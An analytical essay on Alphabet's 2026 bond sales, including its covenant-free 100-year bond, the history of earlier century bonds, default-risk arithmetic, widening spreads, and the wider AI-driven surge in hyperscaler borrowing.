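Anthony Canales, head of global research at Covenant Review, said most investment-grade bonds include a change-of-control covenant, according to Reuters' *Alphabet bonds' lack of guardrails highlights investor confidence* (2026). People usually reply that the strongest borrowers don't need to offer such terms. Jordan Chalfin, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, told Reuters, "I wouldn't expect there to be any real covenant protections."

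The reply is only partly right, because most companies with strong credit still grant this basic protection, even though they promise less than companies with weak credit. Canales himself thought the very largest companies could leave it out because investors saw little risk of needing it.

Covenant Review's complaint that Alphabet set a bad precedent by promising less than its rivals is less convincing. Canales told Reuters the same week that Meta's bonds of October 2025 and Oracle's of 2 February also lacked change-of-control and other basic covenants, so Alphabet was following its rivals at least as much as leading them. Oracle's omission is harder to defend than Alphabet's, because a company rated BBB is only a few steps from losing investment grade.

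Lending to Alphabet without covenants is much easier to justify for three years than for 100, because nobody can say who will own or run the company in 2080. A lender who wants the money back in 2029 can judge Alphabet from its current accounts and would probably gain little from covenants.

Some promises would be nearly useless by 2126. If Alphabet had agreed to owe no more than $200 billion, and prices rose by 2% a year, that limit would be worth about $28 billion in today's money by then. A limit on secured and subsidiary debt as a percentage of assets would last better because it would grow with the company. A guarantee from Google, or a right to be repaid after a damaging takeover, would also last better because neither depends on a forecast. Lenders could reasonably have asked for any of these, but orders for the 100-year bond were almost ten times the amount on sale, so Alphabet had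 no reason to agree.

### What happened to earlier 100-year bonds

Of the best-known 100-year bonds sold by companies and charities, one has ended in a failure to pay.

| Borrower | Year of sale | Coupon | What happened to the borrower | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walt Disney | 1993 | 7.55% | Still a leading entertainment company | No missed payments |
| Coca-Cola | 1993 | 7.375% | Still a leading drinks company | No missed payments |
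| IBM | 1996 | 7.125% | Lost its dominance in computing but remains large | No missed payments |
| Motorola | 1997 | 5.22% | Split in two in 2011 | Almost certainly paid throughout |
| J.C. Penney | 1997 | 7.625% | Bankrupt in 2020 | Stopped |
| EDF (sterling) | 2014 | 6% | Lost several rating grades; fully nationalised in 2023 | No missed payments |
| Oxford University (sterling) | 2017 | 2.544% | Still a leading university | No missed payments |
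| Wellcome Trust (sterling) | 2018 | 2.517% | Still one of the largest medical charities | No missed payments |

Disney borrowed $300 million and kept the right to repay early, according to *Study* (findvalue23, 2026), a blog post about earlier 100-year bonds. The Oxford and Wellcome bonds pay coupons less than half as high as Alphabet's. At the yield Alphabet paid in February, a bond like Oxford's would be worth about 42% of its face value, even though the university has made every payment due.

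Motorola's lenders have done much better than Michael Burry's cautionary comparison suggests. *Debt and Credit Facilities*, a table of debts at its successor, Motorola Solutions, lists $93 million of the 100-year bond at the end of both 2024 and 2025. It also lists almost $2 billion of notes the company sold in 2025, at coupons between 4.85% and 5.55%. Lenders would be unlikely to accept those rates if the company had stopped paying its existing debts.

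Motorola's 2011 split is also a precedent for a split of Alphabet. Motorola put the mobile phone business that had made it famous into a separate company, which Google bought a year later. The 100-year bond stayed with the business that sells radios to police and emergency services. That business turned out to be the healthier of the two, but the bondholders didn't choose which company would owe them money.

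### How J.C. Penney's lenders lost their money

The American department store chain J.C. Penney had an A rating from S&P when it borrowed $500 million for 100 years. Business Insider's *JCPenney's 100-Year Bond Gamble Falls Apart* describes a smooth bond sale after a record holiday season. By 2013, S&P had cut the rating to CCC-, far below investment grade, and the bond was trading at 67% of its face value.

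The same article gives the coupon as 7-3/8%, but Petition's *New Chapter 11 Bankruptcy Filing* gives it as 7.625%. The second figure fits better because, at a price of 67, it produces the 11.38% yield that Business Insider reports.

Penney's sales fell from $19.9 billion in 2007 to $10.7 billion in 2019, according to Fortune (2020). The company filed for bankruptcy in May 2020, after the pandemic closed its stores. The unsecured noteholders shared $750,000 in cash and a right to possible later payments, which their trustees declared worthless in early 2024, according to ElevenFlo's *JCPenney*, an AI-assisted article on a bankruptcy blog. Their claims totaled about $1.35 billion, so the cash came to about 56 cents for each $1,000 they were owed, before the trustees took their expenses.

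The people who lent to Penney in 1997, when it was strong, got so little because later lenders ranked ahead of them. The later lenders could demand security because Penney had become weak. Penney pledged assets to its banks and to the buyers of notes due in 2023 and 2025, then borrowed another $900 million during the bankruptcy on terms that protected those lenders even more. Alphabet's lenders have no contractual protection against later lenders ranking ahead of them in the same way.

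Even so, the original buyers made a profit if Penney paid every coupon until March 2020. Someone who bought at face value would have collected about $175 of interest on each $100 over 23 years. Even after losing the $100 itself in the bankruptcy, that investor would have earned about 5.3% a year. US government bonds would have paid more, since 30-year yields were well over 6% in early 1997.

An original buyer who sold in 2013 at $67 per $100 of face value earned about 6.5% a year. Whoever bought at that price and held on collected roughly $50 of interest before Penney went bankrupt almost seven years later, and so lost about a quarter of the investment. That buyer had plenty of warning, because contracts that insure lenders against default implied a chance of nearly 65% that Penney would fail within five years and 85% within ten.

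Alphabet's bond pays a smaller coupon, so its lenders would have collected less interest before a default. If Alphabet paid interest for 23 years and then defaulted, leaving bondholders nothing, someone who bought the bond in February 2026 would have earned about 3.1% a year, far less than on a gilt.

A falling bond price is also a poor way to spot a borrower that will fail as J.C. Penney did. During a few months in 2013, Penney's bond fell by 21%. Over about the same period, IBM's 100-year bond fell by 18%, and one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had the highest possible credit rating, fell by 19.3%. Rising interest rates caused most of the drop in all three.

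### The bonds nobody quotes

Famous cases are a biased sample. Writers remember Motorola and Penney because they declined, and Disney and Coca-Cola because their names are well known. In 2013, Business Insider cited a much fuller count from the data service IFR, of 65 American 100-year bonds sold since Disney's in 1993. They had a combined face value of $16.29 billion, an average of about $250 million. The count doesn't show whether the borrowers paid, so the default rate among them could be higher or lower than the one in eight in the table.

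GIS UK, an investment firm, writes that only 17 of 38 American companies that have sold 100-year debt since 1990 still have publicly traded shares. It gives no source for these numbers, and they are weak evidence about default, because a company's shares also stop trading when another company buys it, and the buyer normally takes over its debts.

If the count is right, though, it suggests that Alphabet's lenders should worry more about takeovers than they seem to. Most of these bonds date from the 1990s, so fewer than half of the companies remained independent after roughly 29 years. At that pace, about 6% would still be independent after 100 years. A merger or buyout before 2126 is therefore quite likely, even for a company that never comes close to bankruptcy, and Alphabet's contract gives lenders especially weak protection against one.

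### Whether 100-year bonds mark market tops

Alex Ralph's remark that such bonds tend to signal a market peak is hard to test because it depends on which market he means. By IFR's count, 1997 was the busiest year for American 100-year bonds. The S&P 500 share index rose by more than 50% between the end of that year and its peak in March 2000, so anyone who sold shares because of those bonds sold more than two years too early.

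The claim looks better for company debt. Spreads were small in 1997 and widened sharply in 1998, when Russia defaulted and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed. The claim fails completely for interest rates, because long-term US yields fell during most of the next two decades, which made a coupon of 7% or more very valuable.

GlobalCapital chose more recent examples, which mark different kinds of peaks. Rabobank's bond marks a peak in the bank's credit rating, and Austria's marks a peak in bond prices. The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia sold four 100-year bonds between 2019 and 2022, the last just before the war in Ukraine cut off its cheap Russian gas and drove up interest rates. Only that last sale was well timed as a warning. Austria's bond more than doubled in price in the three years after its sale, before the losses began.

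With this much freedom, the claim is almost bound to come true. Suppose shares, spreads, interest rates and some important industry each peak once every eight years, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them will peak within three years of any date is

1 − (5/8)⁴ = 85%

A person who picked dates from a hat could build an impressive list of market tops.

A weaker connection is still plausible. Companies like to borrow for a century when long-term interest rates look low to them, and lenders agree when they feel confident or badly want extra yield. Both are more common when bonds are expensive, and investors who buy expensive bonds tend to earn less. A 100-year bond would then be a sign that lenders are getting modest terms, but it wouldn't show when those terms might improve.

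Most of the sales came in a few favourable periods, such as the mid-1990s and the years of very low interest rates before 2022. The 65 bonds therefore provide only a handful of independent observations, and a complete list would add few more.

### How much a distant default matters

Suppose Alphabet has a 0.5% chance of defaulting in any given year. Its chance of reaching 2126 without a default is

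0.995¹⁰⁰ = 61%

A 39% chance of default on a loan is less bad for lenders than it sounds, because most of those defaults would happen after lenders had received nearly all the value they paid for.

| Years after the sale | Chance of no default so far | Share of the bond's February value already received |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 45% |
| 20 | 90% | 70% |
| 30 | 86% | 83% |
| 50 | 78% | 95% |
| 100 | 61% | 100% |

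The right-hand column discounts each payment at the 6.142% yield, so it measures what the payments were worth to a buyer in February.

A constant risk is unrealistic for a company as strong as Alphabet, which is much less likely to default in 2030 than in 2080. If the yearly chance of default is instead 0.1% for 20 years and 1% after that, the chance of lasting the century falls to 44%, but the bond is worth more because defaults tend to come later. If lenders lose £60 of every £100 in a default, the expected loss, discounted at gilt yields, falls from about £5.10 to £3.95.

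To see whether the February yield paid for the risk, one can treat the bond as lasting forever, which changes its value very little. In an average year, the lender collects the yield *c* unless the company defaults, which happens with probability *p*. In a default the lender recovers a share *R* of the face value. To do as well as with a gilt that returns *r*, the lender needs

*c* × (1 − *p*) − *p* × (1 − *R*) = *r*

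The gilt due in 2057 yielded 5.36% in February, calculated on the same annual basis as Alphabet's bond. If *p* is 0.5% and lenders recover 40%, *c* has to be 5.69%. Alphabet's bond yielded 6.14%, almost half a percentage point more than lenders needed to cover this risk.

The same equation gives the yearly chance of an Alphabet default above which a gilt would be the better choice. The first figure in each cell is that break-even rate, and the second is the chance that Alphabet would go 100 years without defaulting at that rate.

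| Compared with | Lenders recover 40% | Lenders recover nothing, as with Penney |
|---|---|---|
| Gilt due 2057 | 1.2%; 30% | 0.7%; 48% |
| Gilt due 2073 | 1.9%; 15% | 1.2%; 31% |

On these figures, lenders could think Alphabet more likely than not to default before 2126 and still expect to earn more than on gilts. That answers much of the mockery of the bond. But some of the spread has to compensate lenders for other things, such as the difficulty of selling a £1 billion bond quickly, so a buyer who accounts for these can tolerate less default risk than the table shows.

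Without the missing covenants, a future owner could load Alphabet with secured debt, which would make default more likely (*p*) and reduce what lenders recover (*R*). Measured against the 2057 gilt, the bond's extra yield covers a default risk of 1.2% a year if lenders recover 40%, but only 0.7% if they recover nothing. A clause that prevented such a loss would be worth much more to lenders than Alphabet seems to have paid in February to leave it out.

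### Evidence that would settle the argument

The most useful missing evidence is a list of every 100-year bond, including those from companies few people remember, with each bond's covenants, spread at sale and all payments to holders. IFR's 65 bonds would be a good start. The list would show the actual default rate and how often lenders lost money because of a takeover or new secured debt rather than a failing business. Researchers could also use it to test the market-top claim, provided they decided what counts as a top, and how soon after a sale it has to come, before looking at the results.

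The value of covenants is easier to measure. Researchers could compare the yields on long bonds from companies with the same rating, with and without change-of-control protection. If lenders get only a few basis points more for going without it, February's buyers gave up little by market standards, although the market may be underpricing a risk that takes decades to appear.

For Alphabet, the figure to watch is its subsidiaries' debt. If that stays near $2.5 billion, the bond's low ranking will make little practical difference. But Google's leases and loans could grow to hundreds of billions of dollars without Alphabet breaking any promise to the lenders of 2026, and far more debt would then rank ahead of theirs.

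## What lenders charged Alphabet after February

Alphabet sold about $60 billion of bonds between May and November 2026, almost twice what it had raised in February, but lenders charged more. The spread over US government debt on its 40-year dollar bonds rose from 95 basis points in February to 130 in August.

### Nine more sales

The May figures in the table come from Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in €9 Billion Offering and Inaugural C$8.5 Billion Offering* (2026), a company filing on the euro and Canadian notes, and Alphabet's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) on the yen notes. The Australian figures come from Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Inaugural A$5.5 Billion AUD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026). The interest rates are coupons on fixed-rate notes, except in the Hong Kong and Singapore rows, which show yields from EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond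 Sales* (2026). The table includes February's dollar sale for comparison.

| Sale | Amount | Reported orders | Interest rates | Longest note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | $20 billion | over $100 billion | 3.70% to 5.75% | 40 years |
| Early May | €9 billion | – | 3.20% to 4.80% | 37 years |
| Early May | C$8.5 billion | – | 3.65% to 5.00% | 30 years |
| May | ¥576.9 billion | – | 1.97% to 4.60% | 40 years |
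| 6 August | $25 billion | about $115 billion | 4.50% to 6.50% | 40 years |
| Late August | A$5.5 billion | – | 5.20% to 6.90% | 20 years |
| 2 November | €6 billion | over €17 billion | – | 19 years |
| 12 November | Hong Kong dollars | – | 4.35% to 5.20% | 10 years |
| 12 November | Singapore dollars | – | 2.50% to 3.80% | 30 years |
| 19 November | C$6 billion | – | – | – |

Alphabet's filing gives a total of C$9.5 billion for the May notes in Canadian dollars, but the four notes it lists add up to C$8.5 billion, which matches Cleary Gottlieb's figure.

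In the first nine months of the year, Alphabet sold $45 billion of dollar notes and $35.8 billion of notes in other currencies, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026). Excluding February's $31.5 billion, the total was about $49 billion. The euro and Canadian notes it sold in November added roughly $11 billion, and the Hong Kong and Singapore notes added more. Alphabet's August dollar sale was the largest by any company that month, according to The DESK's *Alphabet leads August issuance race*.

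Alphabet owed nothing in five of these currencies at the end of 2025, so these sales show that many new investors will lend to it. They are weaker evidence of whether American lenders would have bought the same bonds without asking for a higher spread.

Most of the new lenders also preferred shorter loans. About 91% of the yen notes fall due within ten years, and the 30-year note made up less than 2% of the sale. Only A$1 billion of the A$5.5 billion runs for 20 years. In the August dollar sale, by contrast, Alphabet sold $10 billion of notes lasting 20 years or more. That was 40% of the total, up from 36% in February, so investors were still willing to buy long-term dollar debt.

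Euro lenders bid for almost three times the amount on sale in November, according to *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (Kitson, 2026). Two trading days earlier, Alphabet's market value had fallen by about $500 billion.

In May Alphabet sold a euro note due in 2063, but the longest one it sold in November ran for 19 years. Lenders may have been less willing to lend for so many years, or Alphabet may not have wanted to fix such a high rate for decades.

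Borrowing euros had already become more expensive by May. Alphabet's older euro notes due in 2034 have a coupon of 3.125%, while the 2034 notes it sold in May 2026 pay 3.625%. For debt due in 2045, the coupon rose from 3.875% to 4.5%. These rates include the rise in European government yields, so the spreads on similar notes in May and November would better show how euro lenders' view of Alphabet changed over the summer.

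### Two dollar sales, six months apart

The dollar sales are easier to compare, because Alphabet sold notes of the same seven lengths both times.

| | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Amount sold | $20 billion | $25 billion |
| Peak orders | over $100 billion | about $115 billion |
| Orders per dollar sold | over 5 | 4.6 |
| Opening spread, 40-year note | 120 basis points | 155 basis points |
| Final spread, 40-year note | 95 basis points | 130 basis points |

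The sale again showed the usual signs of success. Orders were larger than in February, and the banks again cut the opening spread on the 40-year note by 25 basis points. Alphabet had considered raising $20 billion to $25 billion and chose the higher amount, according to Channel Insider's *Alphabet Prices $25B Bond Sale as AI Infrastructure Spending Climbs* (2026).

But the final spread was more than a third higher. The order books also measure demand at different prices, and some investors who bid in August, when the banks opened at 155, would probably have stayed away at 120. The $115 billion therefore does not show that lenders were keener than in February.

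Alphabet raised its spending forecast in July, and bonds from the large technology companies sold off in the weeks before the August sale. By late July, the price of insuring Alphabet's debt against default had reached a record, as it had for several other AI companies, according to Financial News' *Big Techs Sink Under Debt in the 'AI Bonanza'* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

The banks responded by initially offering some of the notes at yields as much as 40 basis points above those on Alphabet's existing debt, Advisor Perspectives reported. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, said that deals like this needed higher concessions "due to investor appetite softening".

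Most of that initial concession was gone by the end of the day, at least on the 40-year note, whose spread fell from 155 basis points to 130. If the opening spread included the full 40-point concession, Alphabet's comparable bonds were trading at 115, and lenders got about 15 basis points for buying the new note instead of an old one. If the opening spread included less, the final concession was smaller.

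The concession was probably close to zero in February, because the spreads on the long notes hardly moved once trading began. Dina (2026) reports in *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up* that Alphabet had to offer higher yields than some of its outstanding bonds paid.

The spread on Alphabet's existing long bonds widened from 95 to at least 115 basis points in the six months before the August sale. At least 20 of the 35 extra basis points that lenders charged in August therefore came from trading before the sale, and at most 15 came from the need to find buyers for $25 billion in one day.

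### What the higher price cost

Davis Polk's list of the August coupons makes it possible to compare the total rate on each length of note.

| Length of note | February coupon | August coupon | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.700% | 4.625% | 0.925 |
| 5 years | 4.100% | 4.875% | 0.775 |
| 7 years | 4.400% | 5.200% | 0.800 |
| 10 years | 4.800% | 5.450% | 0.650 |
| 20 years | 5.500% | 6.250% | 0.750 |
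| 30 years | 5.650% | 6.375% | 0.725 |
| 40 years | 5.750% | 6.500% | 0.750 |

If Alphabet had borrowed February's $20 billion in August instead, in the same seven amounts, it would have paid about $1,112 million a year in interest rather than $961 million. The difference of $151 million a year is a fair measure of what it gained by borrowing early.

The coupon on Alphabet's 40-year bonds rose by 75 basis points. The spread over US government yields rose by 35, so lenders' changing view of Alphabet accounts for less than half of the increase. The other 40 or so came from higher government yields, which every borrower had to pay.

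Higher government yields seem to explain even more of the increase in Alphabet's borrowing cost on the five-year note. An Oracle bond due in early 2031 yielded 6.23% in late July, about 180 basis points more than the five-year Treasury, according to Real Investment Advice. That puts the Treasury yield near 4.4%, up from 3.74% when Alphabet sold its notes in February. At that yield, Alphabet's August coupon of 4.875% would include a spread of around 45 to 50 basis points, compared with 43 in February. Treasury yields fell slightly in early August, so the spread was probably higher, perhaps 60.

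This suggests that lenders raised their price mainly on long loans, perhaps because they were still confident that Alphabet could repay them in 2031 but had become less sure what the company would look like, or how much it would owe, in 2066.

The higher spread is a small expense for Alphabet. Even if it had paid an extra 35 basis points on all $25 billion, its interest bill would have risen by $87.5 million a year, about as much cash as its operations generate in four or five hours. An increase like this won't stop the company from building data centres. It matters more to existing bondholders, who have lost money.

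### Where February's dollar notes trade

By August, lenders who bought the 40-year dollar note in February had lost about as much as buyers of the 100-year sterling bond had lost by July. Alphabet's new 40-year note yielded about 6.5%, and the February note would have yielded between 6.35% and 6.5%, depending on the size of the concession. At those yields, the February note, which has a 5.75% coupon, would have been worth between $89 and $91 per $100 of face value, down from $99.30 at the sale. At least a third of that fall, and perhaps nearly half, came from the wider spread.

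Shorter notes lost less because their holders get their money back sooner. Kitson reported that the 4.1% note due in 2031 was trading at around 95.43 on 2 November, a little over 4% below the 99.673 it had sold for nine months earlier. Holders had received one interest payment of $2.05 per $100 and had earned part of the next, which made up for most of the loss.

At 95.43 the note yielded about 5.3%, or 114 basis points more than at the sale. The February yield divides neatly into its two parts:

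3.74% (five-year Treasury) + 0.43% (spread) = 4.17%

The November yield is harder to divide between government yields and Alphabet's spread without the Treasury yield at the same moment, but rough limits are possible. Alphabet's spread would have had to rise from 43 basis points to 100 to explain half of the increase. That seems too high with its rating unchanged, given that Oracle, whose credit rating was at the bottom of investment grade, was paying a spread of 180 on a similar bond in late July. If Alphabet's spread had doubled to 86, government yields would still account for about 71 of the 114 basis points, or roughly three-fifths.

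So a general rise in interest rates probably caused most of the loss on this note, as it did on the 100-year bond. Anyone who bought a five-year Treasury in February would have lost money too.

Ten days after that price, Alphabet sold five-year notes in Hong Kong at a yield of 4.70%, about 0.6 percentage points below the yield on the 2031 dollar note. Hong Kong keeps its currency within a narrow band against the US dollar, so this saving carries much less exchange-rate risk than the saving from the franc notes' low coupons. A currency swap might cancel the saving, and dollar yields may have fallen during those ten days. Still, the gap is large enough to give Alphabet a good reason to borrow in Hong Kong, however dollar lenders viewed its credit.

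### The rating agencies stayed put

When Alphabet sold its Canadian notes on 19 November, it had the same credit ratings as in February, Aa2 from Moody's and AA+ from S&P, according to Reuters' *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026). Both agencies had a "stable" outlook, which means they saw no particular reason to expect the ratings to change.

By then Alphabet had reported two quarters of negative free cash flow, but S&P had expected deficits. In August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast negative cash flow at six large AI spenders, including Alphabet, in both 2026 and 2027. A rating that already allows for deficits in both years won't fall just because one occurs.

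S&P thinks Alphabet and Microsoft have more room on their balance sheets than the other companies, according to The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis*. The agency also adjusts these companies' debt to include obligations that behave like debt, even when accountants don't classify them that way, and it assesses guarantees case by case. This is reassuring for Alphabet's lenders because S&P's opinion takes some account of promises that don't appear among Alphabet's borrowings. But those promises could also lead to a downgrade, even if Alphabet sold no more bonds.

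S&P gave Meta a negative outlook on 30 October, which signals a possible downgrade within two years. IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) reported that the agency thought Meta had fewer ways than its rivals to earn money from its AI spending, and couldn't tell how long its cash flow would stay negative. Alphabet can rent its computers to other companies, and Google Cloud's revenue doubled in the year to September. If that growth slowed while spending kept rising, S&P's reasoning about Meta would start to apply to Alphabet.

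Moody's has also become more worried about the group. On 30 November it predicted that Alphabet, four other cloud companies and the smaller CoreWeave would together spend more than $1 trillion in 2027 and rely more on debt to do so. It said this would increase the risk to the banks, credit funds and other investors providing the money, according to *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元，融资风险向贷款机构转移* (2026), a report from the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻.

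### More debt or more doubt

Alphabet's stable ratings and the $115 billion of orders support the view held in February that it was a strong company on good terms with its lenders. Its August dollar sale was larger than its February one and included notes just as long, and it borrowed in five more currencies after February. But within six months lenders wanted over a third more for the same risk, so a sceptic can argue that February's buyers were paid too little.

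I think the sceptic is right about the price of the long notes, at least so far. But the higher spread is weak evidence that lenders expect Alphabet to default. If lenders recover 40% of their money in a default, an extra 35 basis points covers an additional default risk of about half a percentage point a year. Over 40 years, that would add up to an almost one-in-five chance of default beyond what investors feared in February. I find it hard to believe that investors changed their minds that much about a company with such large profits while both agencies left its rating unchanged.

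A simpler explanation is that lenders had more Alphabet debt than they wanted. Alphabet owed about $11 billion at the start of 2025, and according to Dina it has sold more than $114 billion of bonds since then. Funds that limit how much they lend to one company may have been close to that limit by August, and would have wanted a higher yield to buy more.

Alphabet seems to recognise the problem. It told bond dealers in August that it planned to sell dollar bonds twice a year, Dina and Channel Insider reported. A schedule helps lenders because they can keep cash ready for the next sale and worry less about another $25 billion arriving the following month. But they also know that more debt is coming, so a lender who dislikes today's spread can wait six months for a better one. The plan covers only dollar bonds. Alphabet sold Australian dollar notes within three weeks of the August sale and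 notes in four other currencies in November.

If lenders have too much Alphabet debt, the spread on its bonds should shrink during months when Alphabet sells no dollar bonds, as interest and repayments give funds new money to invest, and widen again just before each sale. If lenders have instead come to doubt the company, the spread should stay wide between sales and react more to news about search advertising and cloud profits than to new bonds.

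Alphabet has sold dollar bonds in February and August, so the next sale may well come in February 2027. It expects to say more about its 2027 spending when it reports fourth-quarter results, probably a few days before the sale, as it did this year. The most useful figure will be the concession on the new 40-year note, measured against the existing notes due in 2066. If Alphabet announces a larger budget and still pays a concession of less than 15 basis points, August's price was mostly a temporary effect of the July selloff. If it has to offer 30 basis points while its rating and outlook stay the same, lenders are nearing the limit of how much of its debt they will hold. If S&P or Moody's lowers the outlook first, the spread will have been an early warning about Alphabet's credit.

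## Whether the bond market can absorb the AI companies' borrowing

The hyperscalers found buyers for $229 billion of bonds between January and early October 2026, about a seventh of which came from Alphabet's February sale. But from July, investors wanted a good deal more yield from AI companies than from other borrowers with similar ratings, and the companies' spending plans pointed to even more debt in 2027.

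### How much the hyperscalers borrowed

The five largest cloud companies sold no more than $50 billion of bonds in any year from 2018 to 2024, according to Tianfeng Securities research reported in *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元，此前2018至2024年各年均未超过500亿美元* (2026), a short note on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. In 2025 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $121 billion of US corporate bonds, according to BofA Securities figures in Reuters' *Alphabet's debt raise fuels forecasts for record year in corporate bond sales* (2026). Tianfeng's total for 2026 had reached $228.8 billion by 8 October.

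*Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) gives figures for each company that add up to almost the same amount. Matt Brill runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, which may own some of these bonds.

| Billions of dollars, 2026 | Dollar bonds | Other currencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63 | about 36 | about 99 |
| Alphabet | 45 | about 35 | about 80 |
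| Meta | 25 | – | 25 |
| Oracle | 25 | – | 25 |
| Microsoft | 0 | – | 0 |
| Total | 158 | about 71 | about 229 |

Brill's figures for Alphabet probably leave out the notes it sold in November. He wrote on 30 November, but the figures match the company's note sales in the first nine months of the year.

Counting only dollar bonds, the hyperscalers had sold about 30% more than in the whole of 2025. Some published growth rates are much higher because several large 2025 sales came late in the year. Cloud companies and data-centre developers sold more than six times as much by late October 2026 as in the same part of 2025, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026). But Meta sold its $30 billion at the end of October 2025, and Alphabet and Amazon sold another $32.5 billion of dollar bonds in November, so the 2025 figure leaves out all three sales.

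By Dina's count, hyperscalers' bond sales came to $194 billion between January and July 2026, an increase of almost 80% compared with a year earlier. That implies about $108 billion in the first seven months of 2025, which can't be right if BofA counted $121 billion for the full year and four sales between September and November made up $80.5 billion of it. The 80% increase is almost certainly measured against all of 2025.

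### Why the published totals differ

Estimates of AI borrowing in 2026 range from about $200 billion to almost $700 billion, mainly because they count different borrowers. *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels* (Prior, 2026) gives a figure of $194 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. By August, Bloomberg had counted more than $200 billion for those four plus the chip designer Nvidia and the rocket company SpaceX, excluding debt in other currencies than the dollar.

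The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, counts all debt tied to "advanced computing", whoever sells it. Its total had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that, among private deals, the Fed counts bonds sold under Rule 144A, which lets companies sell to large institutions without registering the bonds for public sale. The Fed leaves out private placements under Section 4(a)(2) of US securities law, which companies often negotiate directly with a few lenders.

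| Count | Total for 2026 | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Dina, to the end of July | $194 billion | Four hyperscalers |
| Bloomberg, to August | over $200 billion | The same four, Nvidia and SpaceX, in dollars only |
| 金融界, to 8 October | $228.8 billion | Five cloud companies |
| 金融界, to late October | almost $368 billion | Cloud companies and data-centre developers |
| EconoTimes, November | $599 billion | AI-related borrowers |
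| Federal Reserve, to October | over $680 billion | All "advanced computing" borrowers |

The hyperscalers' own bonds make up only about a third of the Fed's total for AI borrowing. The rest includes the debt of companies that build data centres and rent them to the hyperscalers.

### What forecasters expected in February

Morgan Stanley's forecast that hyperscalers would borrow $400 billion in 2026 now looks too high. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that four companies raised $50 billion and €15 billion for data centres between 29 October and 5 November. If all four were hyperscalers and sold bonds, the year's total would be about $296 billion, or three-quarters of the forecast. That total is also the top of the range EconoTimes gives for the five largest hyperscalers. The gap may be smaller, because Morgan Stanley, which put 2025 borrowing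 at $165 billion, seems to count more kinds of debt than BofA does.

The companies borrowed less than Morgan Stanley expected, even though they spent far more than expected. In January, Moody's thought the six largest were on track to spend $500 billion on their businesses in 2026. By late July, UBS estimated that six companies would spend about $849 billion.

Some of the difference came from shareholders, as in Alphabet's June share sale, and some from vehicles that borrow on a company's behalf. BlackRock, for example, raised $12.5 billion for a Meta data centre, and that debt doesn't appear among Meta's own bonds.

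Forecasts for the whole market were too low. Barclays expected US companies to sell $2.46 trillion of bonds in 2026, about 12% more than in 2025, but sales through August reached $1.9 trillion, almost 30% more than in the same months of 2025. If sales in the last four months only matched those of 2025, the year's total would be about $2.6 trillion. By late October, company bond sales had broken the record set during the pandemic (Ehsan, 2026, *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record*).

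### How new bonds push down the price of old ones

Suppose the funds that buy dollar bonds manage $5 trillion in total and each puts at most 2% into any one borrower. Together they can hold up to $100 billion of one company's debt. A company that owes $50 billion can easily sell another $25 billion, but if it owes $90 billion, the funds have room for only $10 billion more, even if they all think it is perfectly safe.

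The limit starts to matter well before that, because some funds will want less than their maximum. To sell the next bond, the company has to offer a yield high enough to persuade these funds to buy more or to attract investors who normally buy something else.

That higher yield also lowers the price of the company's older bonds. If the company has $75 billion of bonds with a duration of 8, and sells $25 billion more at a spread 15 basis points higher, the older bonds fall by

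8 × 0.15% = 1.2%

which costs their holders about $900 million. The company pays only $37.5 million a year more on the new bonds. Existing lenders bear most of the cost of a large sale, so they have good reason to ask for a higher spread the next time, in case the company comes back again.

Nick Elfner of Breckinridge said in *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a Reuters report published by KSL, that investors can plan for heavy borrowing if managers tell them about it. He said an unexpected sale a few months after the last one, at a wider spread, damages their confidence.

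Loren Moran, who manages bonds at Wellington Management, said some institutions were close to their limits on exposure to single companies once they included the debt of data-centre project vehicles that those companies support. Debt that a hyperscaler keeps off its own balance sheet can therefore still count towards its lenders' limits.

Limits on lending to a whole industry work the same way. The Fed found that borrowers tied to advanced computing sold about 31% of the investment-grade bonds issued by non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. A fund that capped these borrowers at 15% of its new purchases could have bought only about half its usual share of their bonds.

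### Why other currencies help

When a Swiss pension fund buys Alphabet's franc notes, the purchase doesn't count toward any American fund's limit. If Amazon and Alphabet had sold all their bonds in dollars, American investors would have had to buy $229 billion of the hyperscalers' bonds instead of $158 billion, 45% more.

The relief is only partial, because the largest fund managers lend in many currencies and may count all of a company's bonds towards one limit. If Alphabet's dollar bonds become much cheaper than its euro bonds, after allowing for the cost of a currency swap, some investors will also sell the euro bonds to buy the dollar ones until the gap narrows. Smaller markets also fill up sooner, as the wider spreads on Swiss bonds in November suggest.

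### The July sell-off

Amazon's bond sales show how quickly demand weakened. Orders were 3.4 times the amount sold in March but only 1.6 times in July, according to UBS.

The bonds also traded poorly after they were sold. Bloomberg reported that spreads on about two-thirds of new US investment-grade bonds normally narrow within a few days. Spreads on the big technology companies' new bonds widened instead, by as much as 7 basis points on Amazon's ten-year note and about 5 on Nvidia's. Traders thought SpaceX's $25 billion of bonds, sold in June, had fallen mainly because short-term investors sold them as soon as they could.

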